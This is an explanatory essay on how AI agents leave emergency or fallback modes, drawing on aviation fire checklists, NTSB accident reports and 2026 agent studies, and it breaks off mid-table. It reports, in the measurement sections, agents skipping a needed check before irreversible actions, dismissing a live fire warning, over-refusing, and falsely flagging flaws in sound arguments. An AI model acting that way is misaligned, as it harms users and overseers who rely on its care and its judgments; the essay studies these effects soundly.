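# Whether AI agents leave emergency and fallback modes when conditions change

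## What it means to leave an emergency mode

Most systems that act in a risky environment have an ordinary mode and a more cautious one for when something goes wrong. A driverless car that loses a sensor may pull over and stop. A software agent that finds signs of an intrusion may stop writing to the database it was updating. A pilot who smells burning insulation shuts off the electrical power. Later the sensor comes back, the intrusion turns out to touch only one account, or the smell fades. The agent must then decide whether to return to ordinary operation fully, return in part, or stay in the cautious mode. It is hard to ask whether AI agents make that decision well without first defining some terms.

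A *learned agent* is a system whose choice of actions comes from training, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal) or as a language model, rather than from hand-written rules alone. Its *normal policy* is the way it acts when it has detected no hazard. A *trigger* is the condition that starts an emergency mode, and the *fallback* is the degraded, safe or emergency policy that replaces the normal one. The *exit condition* is the condition under which the fallback should end, which is not necessarily the absence of the trigger. *Reversion* is the return to the normal policy, in whole or in part. *Partial clearance* is a state in which some of what justified the fallback has gone and some remains. A mode or a warning is *latched* if it stays on after its cause has gone, until something resets it. For example, a household circuit breaker stays open after an overload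 has passed, until someone pushes it back.

### The fire checklist of the Cessna 172S

Cessna's 2007 pilot's handbook for the 172S, a small single-engine aircraft, has a fourteen-step checklist for an electrical fire in flight. The checklist makes a good running example because Cessna wrote down how to leave the emergency mode as well as how to enter it.

The fallback has seven steps. The pilot turns off the standby battery and the master switch, which cuts off both the alternator and the main battery. He closes the cabin vents and shuts off the heat and air to avoid drafts, and uses the extinguisher if there is one. Then he turns off the two avionics switches and every other switch except the magnetos. The magnetos produce the engine's ignition spark without drawing on the electrical system, so the engine keeps running.

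The pilot leaves the emergency mode in stages, each with its own condition. He may open the vents and turn the cabin heat and air back on once he is sure that the fire is completely out. He restores electrical power only if the fire is out and the aircraft needs power to reach the nearest suitable landing place. He first checks for circuit breakers that have popped open, and leaves those open. He then turns on the master switch, arms the standby battery and switches on the two avionics circuits one after the other. None of the steps restores the other switches he shut off at the start, so even a pilot who completes the list does not fully return to the normal policy.

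Cessna's conditions sort the flight into four states:

| State | Vents and cabin air | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| Fire burning, or smoke still coming | Closed | Off |
| Smoke and smell gone, pilot not yet sure | Closed | Off |
| Fire certainly out, landing place within reach without power | Open | Off |
| Fire certainly out, power needed to reach a landing place | Open | On, except for circuits with popped breakers |

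While smoke is still entering the cabin, a pilot cannot leave the fallback and can only land. The National Transportation Safety Board, the United States agency that investigates aviation accidents, describes such a case in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a Piper PA-46 that came down near Bandera, Texas, in January 2020. The pilot had turned off the battery master switch, but smoke kept entering the cabin, and the nearest airport was about 13 miles away. He landed immediately, on bad ground. The right wing struck a roadway signpost, which substantially damaged its outboard section, but neither person aboard was hurt.

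When the smoke has stopped but the pilot is unsure, the trigger appears to him to be gone, but the exit condition has not been met. Cessna asks for certainty but offers no test for it, so the pilot has to decide for himself what counts as certain.

In the last two rows, the fire is out, and the only difference is whether the flight needs power. Cirrus, which makes a comparable light aircraft, the SR22, tells its pilots to leave the master switches off if turning them off put out the fire and they are flying by day in visual conditions. Boldmethod, a publisher of flight-training material, points out that such a pilot can call controllers on a mobile phone and navigate with a tablet. In cloud, restoring power may be the right choice, though Boldmethod also warns that this can re-ignite the fire without the pilot noticing straight away. An agent therefore makes a mistake if it restores power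 in the daylight case just because the fire is out, or if it never restores power, even in cloud.

Operators can also return to normal operation through small trials. A pilot writing for AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes flying at night after an electrical failure of this kind. He had no lights or radio, had lowered the landing gear by hand crank, and faced a landing without flaps. He turned the master switch on for a moment, then off. Nothing abnormal followed, so he turned it back on to call the tower. Cirrus similarly recommends that pilots who must have power reactivate the systems one by one, pausing several seconds between them so that they can notice any fault.

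The table does not cover the case where the aircraft needs power but the fire is not out. Cessna's checklist does not permit the pilot to restore power then. The NTSB describes a crew in roughly that position. Their smoke had subsided but not stopped, and they briefly turned the power back on to lower the landing gear. The gear did not respond, and they shut the power off again. Cirrus addresses part of the problem by varying how much power the pilot cuts. In cloud, the SR22 pilot turns off both alternators and one battery but keeps the second battery on, which runs the main flight display for about thirty minutes.

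### Why leaving is a different decision from entering

An agent usually enters a fallback mode because a sign of danger has appeared, and considers leaving when the sign has gone. However, the fallback may have removed the sign without removing the danger. For example, if a pilot smells a faulty wire and cuts the power, the smell stops whether or not anyone has repaired the wire. The pilot then can't tell whether the hazard is over or the fallback is suppressing it. The one direct test is to restore power, but whether to do that is what the pilot is trying to decide.

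The fallback also uses up resources. A pilot who has used the extinguisher may have nothing left for a second fire. And although the pilot can quickly switch everything off together, restoring the systems means considering each one separately, because they differ in how much the flight needs them and how much harm they could do.

Exit conditions range from very lax to absolute, and the Cessna 172S handbook has examples across that range. The carbon monoxide alarm comes on at 50 parts per million and resets itself when the level drops below 50, so its exit condition is the absence of the trigger. Minor disturbances can knock the alternator off line, so the pilot may try once to bring it back, but Cessna forbids a second try if the low-voltage warning returns. After an autopilot malfunction, the pilot may not re-engage the autopilot until someone has corrected the cause, even if it seems to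 work well in the meantime. After an engine fire, the pilot may not restart the engine at all.

A past emergency can also be a good reason for an agent to behave differently, as long as it still bears on the choice. For example, when the airspeed display fails, Cessna tells the pilot to check the breakers for the sensors behind it and push an open one back in, but only once. After an electrical fire, the pilot must leave any open breaker alone. The breaker looks the same in both cases, but the circumstances in which it opened differ, so a pilot who treated the two alike would be making a mistake.

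### Leaving too early and staying too long

*Premature exit* means leaving the fallback before the exit condition is met. The original hazard then returns and may be worse. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) concerns a Cessna 310R, an older twin-engine aircraft, that crashed at Sanford, Florida, on 10 July 2007. The day before, another pilot had smelled burning when the weather radar malfunctioned. He turned the radar off and pulled its breaker, the smell went away, and he flew for more than an hour without further trouble. On the next flight, a new crew reported a problem about ten minutes after takeoff and crashed about two minutes later. Both pilots and three people on the ground died.

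The NTSB thinks one of the new pilots probably pushed the radar breaker back in. This is a reconstruction, because damage to the wreckage prevented physical confirmation and investigators could not conclusively determine the origin of the fire. It is supported by the fact that the plane flew for an hour without incident with the breaker out, while the next flight lasted only ten minutes. In the NTSB's account, pulling the breaker had stopped a symptom without fixing the underlying fault.

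In the same letter, the NTSB objects to the old habit of resetting a popped breaker once, because damage to wiring accumulates and cutting the power only pauses it. Each reset therefore starts with a more damaged wire than the last. The habit rested on the assumption that a reset does little harm, since the breaker will pop again if the fault is still there, and the Sanford aircraft's handbook allowed a reset after about three minutes of cooling. A trial return to normal operation is a sound way to test an exit condition only if a failed trial leaves things about as they were. By that standard, the AOPA pilot's one-second test looks less safe, but he had a reason to take the risk, whereas the Sanford crew were on a short flight in clear weather and did not need weather radar.

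*Overlong persistence* means staying in the fallback after the exit condition is met. During that time, the system goes without whatever the fallback has switched off. According to AOPA, a light aircraft without electrical power loses its lights, electric flaps and some flight instruments, among other things. Losing these is tolerable at noon near an airport but much less so at night or in cloud.

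United Airlines flight 497 shows how losses can mount when a crew doesn't leave an emergency configuration. In April 2011 the Airbus A320 was climbing out of New Orleans when its crew received a warning of smoke in the avionics. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the flight, neither pilot smelled smoke, and under the procedure they were to continue only if they did. The captain continued anyway and took a step out of order, which put the aircraft into its emergency electrical configuration. The crew did not complete a second procedure that would have restored both main generators. When they lowered the landing gear, the aircraft switched to battery power. One thrust reverser failed to deploy after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway. None of the 109 people aboard was injured, and inspectors later found no trace of fire or smoke on the aircraft.

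The example is imperfect because the crew entered the fallback by mistake and never considered whether to leave it. They were hurrying to land, and the captain's recent training had stressed that a few minutes' delay with a fire aboard can lose the aircraft. But there was no fire, and the harm came from the emergency configuration and the haste around it.

### Four ways to stay

Saying that an agent "stayed in the fallback" describes only which mode was on. The agent may have stayed there for any of four reasons, which require different fixes.

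The agent may not have noticed the change. A pilot who uses the extinguisher and never checks again does not know that the fire is out. Checking is harder when warnings are latched, meaning that they stay lit after the fault has cleared. If an agent takes the warning lamp as proof of fire, it will stay in emergency mode for as long as the lamp is lit. But it may leave while the fire is still burning if it assumes the lamp is only latched. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in a simulated cockpit, quotes a model that explained away a live fire warning in this way.

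An agent may also notice that it is in an emergency mode and not act. The captain of flight 497 said aloud that the aircraft was in its emergency electrical configuration, then turned to the radio and to flying, and did not finish the procedure. His first officer assumed he had. Better sensors would not have helped, because the crew already had the information.

An agent may also notice that conditions have changed and judge that staying in the emergency mode is better. This judgment may be wrong, as when an agent keeps the cabin heat off after the fire is certainly out because there was a fire recently, a reason given by some of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested. It may also be correct, since a mistaken return to normal operation can do far more harm than a longer wait. Whether it is correct depends on what the agent believed about the hazard and what it stood to lose by staying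 or returning.

Finally, the agent may not have had permission to leave. A pilot who keeps a failed autopilot off until a mechanic has repaired it is obeying Cessna's rule, even if he is sure that the fault has cleared. If the rule is too strict, whoever wrote it is responsible. Counting him among pilots who fail to notice that the fault has cleared would be unfair, and it would lead people to correct the pilot instead of the rule.

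### Who holds the decision

A fixed rule, a separate monitor, the agent itself, or a human outside the loop can end a fallback. A carbon monoxide alarm follows a fixed rule when it resets below its threshold. Such a rule is predictable and simple to implement, but it covers only the situations its designer foresaw. A separate monitor is a device or program that watches the agent or the machine and has authority over the mode. The 172S pilot is an agent who ends the fallback himself, when he decides that he is sure about the fire. In a learned agent, training has shaped the judgment of when to leave, along with the rest of the agent's behavior. A human outside the loop can also keep the decision, like the mechanic who releases the autopilot or an operator who has to approve an AI agent's return to normal work.

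An emergency mode need not be started and ended by the same party. In the Cessna 172S, a sensor automatically disconnects the alternator if the charging voltage rises above about 31.75 volts, but the pilot has to reconnect it by hand and gets only one try. Designers often let a device stop something automatically but want a person to decide whether to restart it.

The arrangement fails when the person formally responsible for the decision does not make it. At Sanford, the maintenance staff were responsible, with the pilots as a last check. Three managers discussed the radar fault on the day of the report, but nobody examined the aircraft, put a collar on the breaker, or put a placard in the cockpit to show that the breaker should stay out. The ordinary engine-start checklist required all circuit breakers to be in. If the NTSB's reconstruction is right, the fallback ended when someone pushed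 the breaker back in, either to follow that checklist or out of habit, and the normal policy that resumed contained no record of why the breaker had been out.

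## How persistence is measured

An agent may stay in a fallback mode because the present state calls for it or because of what happened earlier, and observing that it has stayed doesn't show which. Suppose a pilot still has the electrical power off ten minutes after a fire. Any pilot in that seat might leave it off, because the fire may still be smoldering or the airport is already in sight. Or he may leave it off because he has just had a fire, while a pilot who came fresh to the same cockpit would turn it on. The emergency has changed the decision only if the fresh pilot would have acted differently.

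This dependence is called *hysteresis*. The agent's current mode depends on the path that led to the current state as well as on the state itself. Engineers sometimes build hysteresis in deliberately by setting different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, so it isn't necessarily a fault in an agent.

Measuring hysteresis takes more than counting how often an agent stays in the same state. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) held multi-turn conversations with three open-weight language models and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. The models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and answered a little under 70% of the time after an answer. Simhi and colleagues add these two probabilities. If the previous turn made no difference, the sum would be 1, because the model would refuse with some probability *p* after either kind of turn and answer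 with probability 1 − *p*. For refusals the sum was 1.57 on one set of questions and 1.59 on another, higher than the sums for flattery or factual errors.

However, Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, so dangerous questions tended to follow dangerous questions, and a model with no memory would refuse both. As an invented example, suppose that half the conversations are on dangerous topics, where a memoryless model refuses 95% of questions, and half are on mild topics, where it refuses 5%. The sum is then 1.81, even though history has no effect. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the questions, but that would happen whether it came from the model's history or from the order of the questions.

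### The fresh-start control

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can test the same present state with and without the emergency behind it. In one set of runs, the agent meets the hazard, enters the fallback and arrives at a state where the hazard has wholly or partly cleared. In the other set, the experimenter puts a new copy of the agent directly into that state. These runs are the *fresh-start control*, and the history effect is the difference between the two sets:

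history effect = P(stays in fallback | emergency in its history) − P(stays in fallback | fresh start)

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher takes 100 agents through a simulated cabin fire, to a point where the fire is certainly out and the flight needs power. Forty leave the power off. She then starts another 100 agents in the same cockpit with no earlier fire, and 15 leave the power off. The history effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. If she had reported only the 40, she would have attributed to the emergency 15 cases that would have happened without it. With samples of this size, the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 37 points, so she could be fairly sure that the history matters but not how much.

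For the states to match, the fresh agent has to find the power already off and the extinguisher already empty. If it found the power on, the experiment would compare turning the power on with not turning it off, which are different decisions.

Matching what the agents know is harder. An agent that went through the fire knows it happened and may have good reason to act on that, as with the popped circuit breakers. To account for this, the experimenter can add another group of fresh agents and give them a written report of the fire. If the agents that went through the fire still behave differently from this group, simply knowing that it happened can't explain the difference.

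No published experiment appears to have run this comparison on a language-model agent in an emergency mode. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Memory Trap*. They gave models low-stakes coding chores in which a user told the models to stop asking for confirmation, and they let the models write notes for later. They then set high-stakes tasks in new sessions, with and without the notes. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check before an irreversible action in under 1% of runs. With them, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The right action was the same in both conditions, so nearly all of the difference is a history effect.

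In that case, a permission to be less careful persisted, which is the opposite of an emergency mode. But Liang and colleagues also found carryover toward caution. In these sessions, a user described being harmed by feedback that had let errors through. When the models later judged sound arguments, Opus 4.7 claimed there were flaws in about 60% of them when it had its notes and about 1% when it didn't.

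Their results also show that, without the control, the effect of memory would look larger than it is. On tasks where the agent carried out a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely in 63% of runs with notes and 33% of runs without them.

### Tests in which the hazard remains

Each test in which the hazard has cleared needs a matching test in which the hazard remains and as little else as possible differs. Otherwise, an agent that always left its fallback mode at the first opportunity would get a perfect score.

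In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) made paired versions of 60 conversations about everyday advice, editing one earlier user message so that a risk was present in one version and absent in the other. In one pair, a driver asks about a garage with 2.10 meters of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall. The final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies were the same in both versions. A language model then judged whether the assistant's final reply supported going ahead.

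| Model | Goes ahead, risk present | Goes ahead, risk cleared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 67.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 64.4 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2 points |

The last column is the useful one because a model that always went ahead would score zero on it, as would a model that never did. The models failed to go ahead in 15 to 29% of the cleared cases, but not all of this is excess caution, because Deng and colleagues count a request for clarification as not going ahead. Their test also doesn't measure whether a model leaves a fallback mode, because the vehicle in the cleared version had always fitted and there was no earlier alarm to recover from.

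An experiment on emergency modes would need both comparisons at once. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example adds 200 runs in which the fire is not out:

| Agents that restore power (invented) | Fire out, power needed | Fire not out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency in the history | 60 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Fresh start | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The emergency made the agents less likely to leave emergency mode when they should, by 25 runs in 100, and more likely to stay in it when they should, by 16 in 100. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave too early and feed a fire that is still burning than to stay too long and fly without power. Someone who saw only the runs where the agents should leave would have concluded that the emergency was only harmful.

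### Rates and times

Experimenters can choose among several measures, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Exit rate | Of the runs still in the fallback when the exit condition is met, the share that leave within a set time |
| Time to exit | Moment the agent leaves − moment the exit condition is met |
| Premature-exit rate | Of the runs that enter the fallback, the share that leave before the exit condition is met |
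| Residual deficit | Performance before the emergency − performance after conditions are restored |
| Area between paths | The gap between performance on the way into the bad conditions and on the way out, added up over the whole range of conditions |

The first three measures require the experimenter to define the exit condition in advance, which is easy to get wrong when the hazard has only partly cleared. If she treats the end of the smoke as the exit condition, she will score a pilot who waits to be certain as too slow. Since a return to normal operation can be partial, she should score each function, such as the vents and the power, separately.

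An exit rate means little without the length of the run. An agent with a 10% chance of leaving a fallback mode on each turn will have left it in 41% of runs after five turns, and in 88% after twenty. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent and publish very different rates if their runs differed in length.

Time to exit avoids this, but some runs end before the agent leaves. Suppose ten agents are in the fallback when the hazard clears. Four leave after two turns, three leave after five, and three are still there when the experiment stops at turn 20. The average for the seven that left is 3.3 turns, which leaves out the agents that persisted longest. Counting the other three as 20 raises the average to 8.3, which is still too low because they would have stayed for an unknown time after turn 20.

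Statisticians call such runs *censored* because the true time is known only to exceed some value. The median can still be calculated here. It is five turns, because fewer than half of the ten agents had left before turn five and seven had left by the end of it. When runs stop at different moments, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each moment when agents leave, the analyst calculates the share that stay, out of those still in the fallback and under observation, and then multiplies these shares together. In the example, 6 of 10 stay at turn two and 3 of the remaining 6 stay at turn five, so the estimated share still in the fallback is 6/10 × 3/6, or 30%. A run that stopped at turn three would count in the turn-two share but not in the turn-five share.

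Treating a run as censored assumes that it stopped for reasons unrelated to the persistence. A run that reaches its time limit meets this assumption. But if a run ends because the aircraft crashed without power, treating it as censored would hide the worst result of staying in a fallback mode too long.

Premature exits also distort measured exit times. An agent that leaves emergency mode before the emergency ends can't be slow to leave afterwards, so exit times alone may make a rash agent look well judged. Experimenters therefore need to report the premature-exit rate alongside exit times.

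### What is still missing after the return

An agent may go back to its normal policy and still perform worse than before. Wu and Huang (2026) measured this kind of loss in *CrystalMem*, using agents that store experience in an external memory. They cut the memory's size limit in steps from 100% to 25% and then raised it back to 100%, testing the agent at every step. Agents using four existing memory-management methods ended at 71 to 89% of their former capability. Those using Wu and Huang's new method, which keeps a compressed trace of each entry and rebuilds from it, ended at 98.4%.

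The residual deficit is the difference between capability at the first step and at the last, *D* = *C*₁ − *C*ₛ. It says nothing about what happened in between, so Wu and Huang also calculate the area between the outward and return paths. With capability *C* plotted against the size limit *b*, which covers a range Δ*b*, the area is

*H* = |∮ *C* d*b*| / (*C*₁ · Δ*b*)

*H* is the average gap between the two paths, as a share of the original capability. For example, suppose capability falls in a straight line from 100 to 60 as the limit shrinks, then climbs back in a straight line to only 80. It averages 80 on the way out and 70 on the way back, so *H* is 0.10. The four existing methods scored between 0.086 and 0.207, and the new one scored 0.010. With the worst method, an agent's capability was lower on the way back than at the same limit on the way out, by an average of about a fifth of its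 original capability.

The area is zero whenever the return retraces the outward path. It can also be zero when the two paths cross, because the parts on either side of the crossing have opposite signs and can cancel, so Wu and Huang aren't quite right that only retracing gives a zero area. A small area is good evidence of recovery only if the residual deficit is small too.

A residual deficit also compares the agent's current performance with its past performance, but a better baseline is how it would perform now if nothing had happened. Wu and Huang approximate this baseline with an agent that received the same experience but had no memory limit. It ended with an average score of 58.8, while an agent that deleted its least recently used entries ended at 40.5. The gap of 18.3 points is close to the deleting agent's before-and-after deficit of 17.6. The two figures could differ much more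 for an agent that was learning quickly.

The agents lost capability because the material was gone, not because they decided to stay in a fallback. Wu and Huang prove that any method that either keeps or deletes whole entries has an expected loss of at least Σ *u*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ), where *u*ₑ is the value of a deleted entry *e* and *p*ₑ is the highest chance that the agent meets the same information again. Better judgment about when to return to normal wouldn't recover that loss.

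Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, applied an area measure to mood. A program outside the language model kept a numerical mood score, updated it after each turn from the sentiment of the conversation, and wrote it into the model's prompt. The same 25-turn conversation turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. What varied was the score's inertia, a number μ that sets how much of its previous movement carries over to the next turn:

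| Mood score | Area | Runs in which mood recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed each turn, nothing kept | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Kept, no inertia (μ = 0) | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Kept, μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Kept, μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

Subaharan built in the hysteresis by writing an update rule that makes the score resist changes of direction, and the area grew as he strengthened the rule. The result is a useful check that the measure responds to inertia, but it isn't evidence that language models have inertia of their own. Subaharan notes that the zero in the first row also holds by construction.

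The last column shows a problem with measuring recovery. Subaharan counts a mood as recovered when it first rises above zero after its lowest point, and gives runs in which this never happens an infinite recovery time. The first and last rows therefore get the same result, although the mood sank and stayed down with strong inertia, while with nothing kept it hovered near zero throughout and had little to recover from. A measure of leaving a mode should include only runs in which the agent clearly entered it.

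His areas are also not on the same scale as Wu and Huang's, and he compares the fall and the rise over time rather than at matching levels of hostility. A conversation that ends friendlier than it began can therefore produce a positive area even in an agent with no memory.

Some authors use "hysteresis" for something desirable. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, follow a definition by McCants in which high hysteresis means that an agent resists drifting from its intended behavior, and low hysteresis is the warning sign. An agent stuck in an emergency mode could score well in that sense. Their index is also puzzling because it is the average distance between an agent's responses to the same probe at two different times, and that distance should grow as the agent drifts.

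### Withdrawing an instruction changes the context

To end an emergency, an experimenter has to change what the agent sees, for example by sending an all-clear message or restoring the original system prompt. Language models can respond differently after almost any change to their context. If the agent behaves differently after the all-clear than it did before the emergency, the difference may be left over from the emergency or may be a reaction to the extra text.

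In the first experiment in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed a model's description of itself from careful to decisive, let the model store memories, and then restored the original description. Another model scored the decisiveness of the replies at 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the reversal, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. But the stored memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, so the model may have stayed decisive simply because the memories showed that its users liked it.

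He then ran a pilot with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the memories with 50 generic technical questions and answers. He measured how far each reply had moved in meaning from the original one, and divided the movement after the reversal by the movement before it. A ratio of 0 would mean a full return, and 1 would mean no return. The ratios were 0.784 and 0.796.

Tallam warns that this does not prove the old behavior persisted. Changing the description without adding any memories shifted the replies about as much as the shift that remained after the reversal (0.153 against 0.149 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.130 against 0.145 for Claude Haiku). The pilot also had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. Because he had written the 50 items in advance, and the changed description was no longer in the context after the reversal, it is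 hard to see how that description could still have been affecting the replies. The pilot is better evidence that irrelevant text can change a model's behavior than that an instruction keeps affecting it after being withdrawn.

Clearing the memory would not be a sufficient test on its own. These models keep nothing between calls, so restoring the original description and emptying the memory would give them exactly the original input, which would guarantee a full return to the original behavior. The more informative condition in Tallam's planned follow-up fills the memory with inert text of the same length.

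The same difficulty arises in training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compared models trained only at one setting with models trained first at a higher setting and then at that one. Over five runs each, the first group averaged 0.29 on a measure of logic and the second averaged −0.12. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, 400 instead of 200. Without runs that spent all 400 steps at the final setting, the difference could be due to the extra training rather than the route.

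A sham emergency is the equivalent of Tallam's inert text for emergency modes. The comparison agent goes through the same number of turns and sees an alarm of the same length raised and then cancelled, but the alarm concerns something unrelated to the fallback. If this agent restores power as slowly as the one that had the fire, the delay comes from the long, interrupted context rather than the fire. Experiments in which models relapse into a requirement the user has revoked need the same control.

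## When staying in the fallback is the right decision

A fresh-start control can show that an emergency changed what an agent did afterwards, but not that the change was a mistake. Switching modes has drawbacks, and an agent that takes them into account will sometimes stay in a fallback that it would not have entered from normal operation.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose an agent believes that the hazard persists with probability *p*. When acting normally, it loses *H* per step if the hazard is there and nothing if it isn't. In the fallback, it loses *c* per step either way. It loses *k* each time it changes mode, in either direction, and it will keep whichever mode it chooses for *n* steps.

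An agent in normal mode expects to lose *npH* if it stays there and *k* + *nc* if it enters the fallback. It should enter when

*npH* > *k* + *nc*, or *p* > (*c* + *k*/*n*)/*H*

An agent already in the fallback loses *nc* by staying and expects to lose *k* + *npH* by leaving. It should leave when

*k* + *npH* < *nc*, or *p* < (*c* − *k*/*n*)/*H*

With *H* = 100, *c* = 10, *k* = 20 and *n* = 10, the agent should enter the fallback when *p* is above 0.12 and leave it when *p* is below 0.08. At *p* = 0.10, the expected loss over the ten steps is 100 in either mode, and switching would add 20, so the agent should stay in the mode it is already in. An agent can therefore show hysteresis without making a mistake.

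The gap also protects an agent whose estimate is noisy. If it used a single threshold of 0.10 and its estimate wobbled between 0.09 and 0.11, it would pay 20 at every wobble. (Control engineers often prevent this with a minimum dwell time, the time a system must spend in one mode before it may switch again.)

The width of the gap is 2*k*/(*nH*), so it depends heavily on how long the choice will last:

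| Steps the choice will last | Enter above | Leave below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.098 |

With two steps left, the agent gains nothing by leaving the fallback, even if it is certain the hazard has gone. A pilot who is a minute from the runway in daylight with the power off is in roughly the same position.

Leaving the fallback can also be harder than entering it. The Cessna pilot can shut everything off at once but has to restore the systems one at a time. If leaving costs 60 in the example and entering still costs 20, the agent should enter above 0.12 as before but leave only below 0.04.

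The rule simplifies heavily by holding *p* fixed over the *n* steps, so it compares leaving now only with not leaving at all. Suppose instead that *p* starts at 0.15 and each step has a 20% chance of ending the hazard for good. Staying for all ten steps costs 100, leaving immediately costs about 87 on average, and leaving after two steps costs about 80. An agent that reapplied the rule at every step, using the number of steps left, would leave after four steps at a cost of about 83. The rule therefore keeps the agent in the fallback slightly too long when a hazard is fading.

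The rule also treats harm as building up step by step. If acting normally under the hazard could destroy the aircraft, the loss happens once, and the agent should leave the fallback only if *k* + *pL* < *nc*, where *L* is the size of that loss. With *L* = 10,000 and the other numbers unchanged, it should leave only when *p*, the chance of danger, is below 0.8%. Staying in the fallback at a 2% chance of danger would look too cautious by the first calculation but sensible by this one.

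### The price of changing a plan

An agent often has more than two options, and other people may have arranged their work around what it is doing. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models an agent whose plan no longer fits current conditions. The agent can repair the plan while keeping most of it, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal, for example by handing the problem to a human.

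Tewari does not discuss emergency modes, but a fallback is also a plan, and it no longer suits the conditions when the hazard partly clears. Repairing the plan means partial reversion, such as opening the cabin vents while leaving the power off, while replanning means deciding from scratch how to fly the rest of the trip.

The choice depends on what Tewari calls effective depth, the share of the plan's actions that the agent has to recheck, including the broken actions and every action that depends on them. If one action breaks at random in a plan of *N* actions, the agent has to recheck 1 + *R*/*N* actions on average, where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. If twelve actions form a single chain, the average is 6.5. If they form three separate chains of four, it is 2.5, and if they are all independent, it is 1. These are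 worst-case figures, because a broken action sometimes has a substitute that leaves everything after it intact.

Repair costs more and produces a worse plan as the damage gets deeper. Replanning has a fixed cost and produces the best plan available, but it usually changes far more of the old one. Tewari puts a price on each change, the *stability price* σ, to represent what it costs the people who approved the plan and the other agents that work alongside. Repair is better than replanning when

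σ × (extra changes from replanning) + (extra computing cost of replanning) > (quality lost by repairing)

The left side shrinks and the right side grows as the damage deepens, so there is a single threshold below which the agent should repair and above which it should replan. If a fresh plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the goal when the damage is deep.

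In Tewari's illustrative values for a plan of 30 actions, the threshold for replanning depends heavily on the penalty for each change to the plan. With no penalty, replanning beats repair once the effective depth of the damage exceeds about 0.32. With a penalty of 0.25 per change, the threshold is about 0.65. Above a penalty of about 0.67 per change, repair is better however deep the damage is.

The stability price, a penalty for the disruption of changing plans, matters more when planning takes fewer resources. At a depth of 0.5 in the same example, the agent should keep a worse, repaired plan if the stability price is at least 0.12. If replanning took no resources, that threshold would rise to 0.27. With no stability price either, the agent should write a new plan at every disturbance. Language models can write plans quickly and with few resources, so Tewari expects agents built on them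 to discard plans constantly unless designers penalize the disruption.

The same cost belongs in *k* when an agent considers leaving a fallback. Suppose a software agent has frozen a database and the staff have moved the day's orders to a spreadsheet. The agent can unfreeze the database in a moment, but the staff then have to move the orders back. An agent that counts only its own effort will return to normal too readily. The effect on staff can also favor leaving. If they are still waiting for the database, each further hour in the fallback disrupts their plans.

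Tewari then considers repeated disruptions. The plan fits the world less and less well, and in each period the agent may carry on, repair, replan or abandon. He proves that if every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, and abandoning isn't already the best choice, the agent should carry on unchanged while the mismatch is small enough. It then keeps a plan that it would not choose if it could start again without penalty. If revisions carried no penalty, revising would always be at least as good as carrying on.

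Each repair also adds to what Tewari calls patch debt, the awkwardness that builds up in a plan as the agent keeps patching it. Once the debt outweighs the advantage of repairing over rebuilding, the agent should rebuild. Similarly, an agent that leaves an emergency mode by granting one exception after another could reach a point where it would do better to end the mode outright. This reasoning depends on Tewari's assumption that patches only make a plan harder to run, though he notes that some repairs tidy it instead.

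*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* is a single-author preprint by Tewari of Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI. He discloses that he may hold investments the subject affects. He checked his results with a separate program, which found no violations in 3,946 randomly generated versions of the basic model. This check can catch errors in the algebra but can't show that the assumptions describe real agents. Tewari ran no experiments on deployed agents, fitted no parameters to data and released no code with the paper. Some outside evidence supports his premise that repair disturbs a plan less than replanning does. He cites experiments with automated planners in which Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) found that repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

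### When to check before deciding

An agent can also spend resources to improve its estimate of the hazard before it chooses a mode. Tewari proves that measuring the damage has value only if the agent thinks the true depth could lie on either side of its threshold, because otherwise the result could not change what it does. If the damage is sure to be deep and making a new plan is better than giving up, the agent should replan without measuring first.

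In the two-threshold example, testing whether the hazard is still present can greatly reduce the agent's expected loss. Suppose the agent is in the fallback at *p* = 0.10 and could run a perfect, harmless test. Without the test, it should stay, for a loss of 100. With the test, it has a 10% chance of finding the hazard and staying, for a loss of 100, and a 90% chance of finding it gone and leaving, for a loss of 20. The average loss with the test is 28, so the test is worth running even if it adds a loss of up to 72, as much as seven steps in the fallback.

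| Probability that the hazard persists | Best choice without a test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Leave | 9 |
| 0.08 | Either | 74 |
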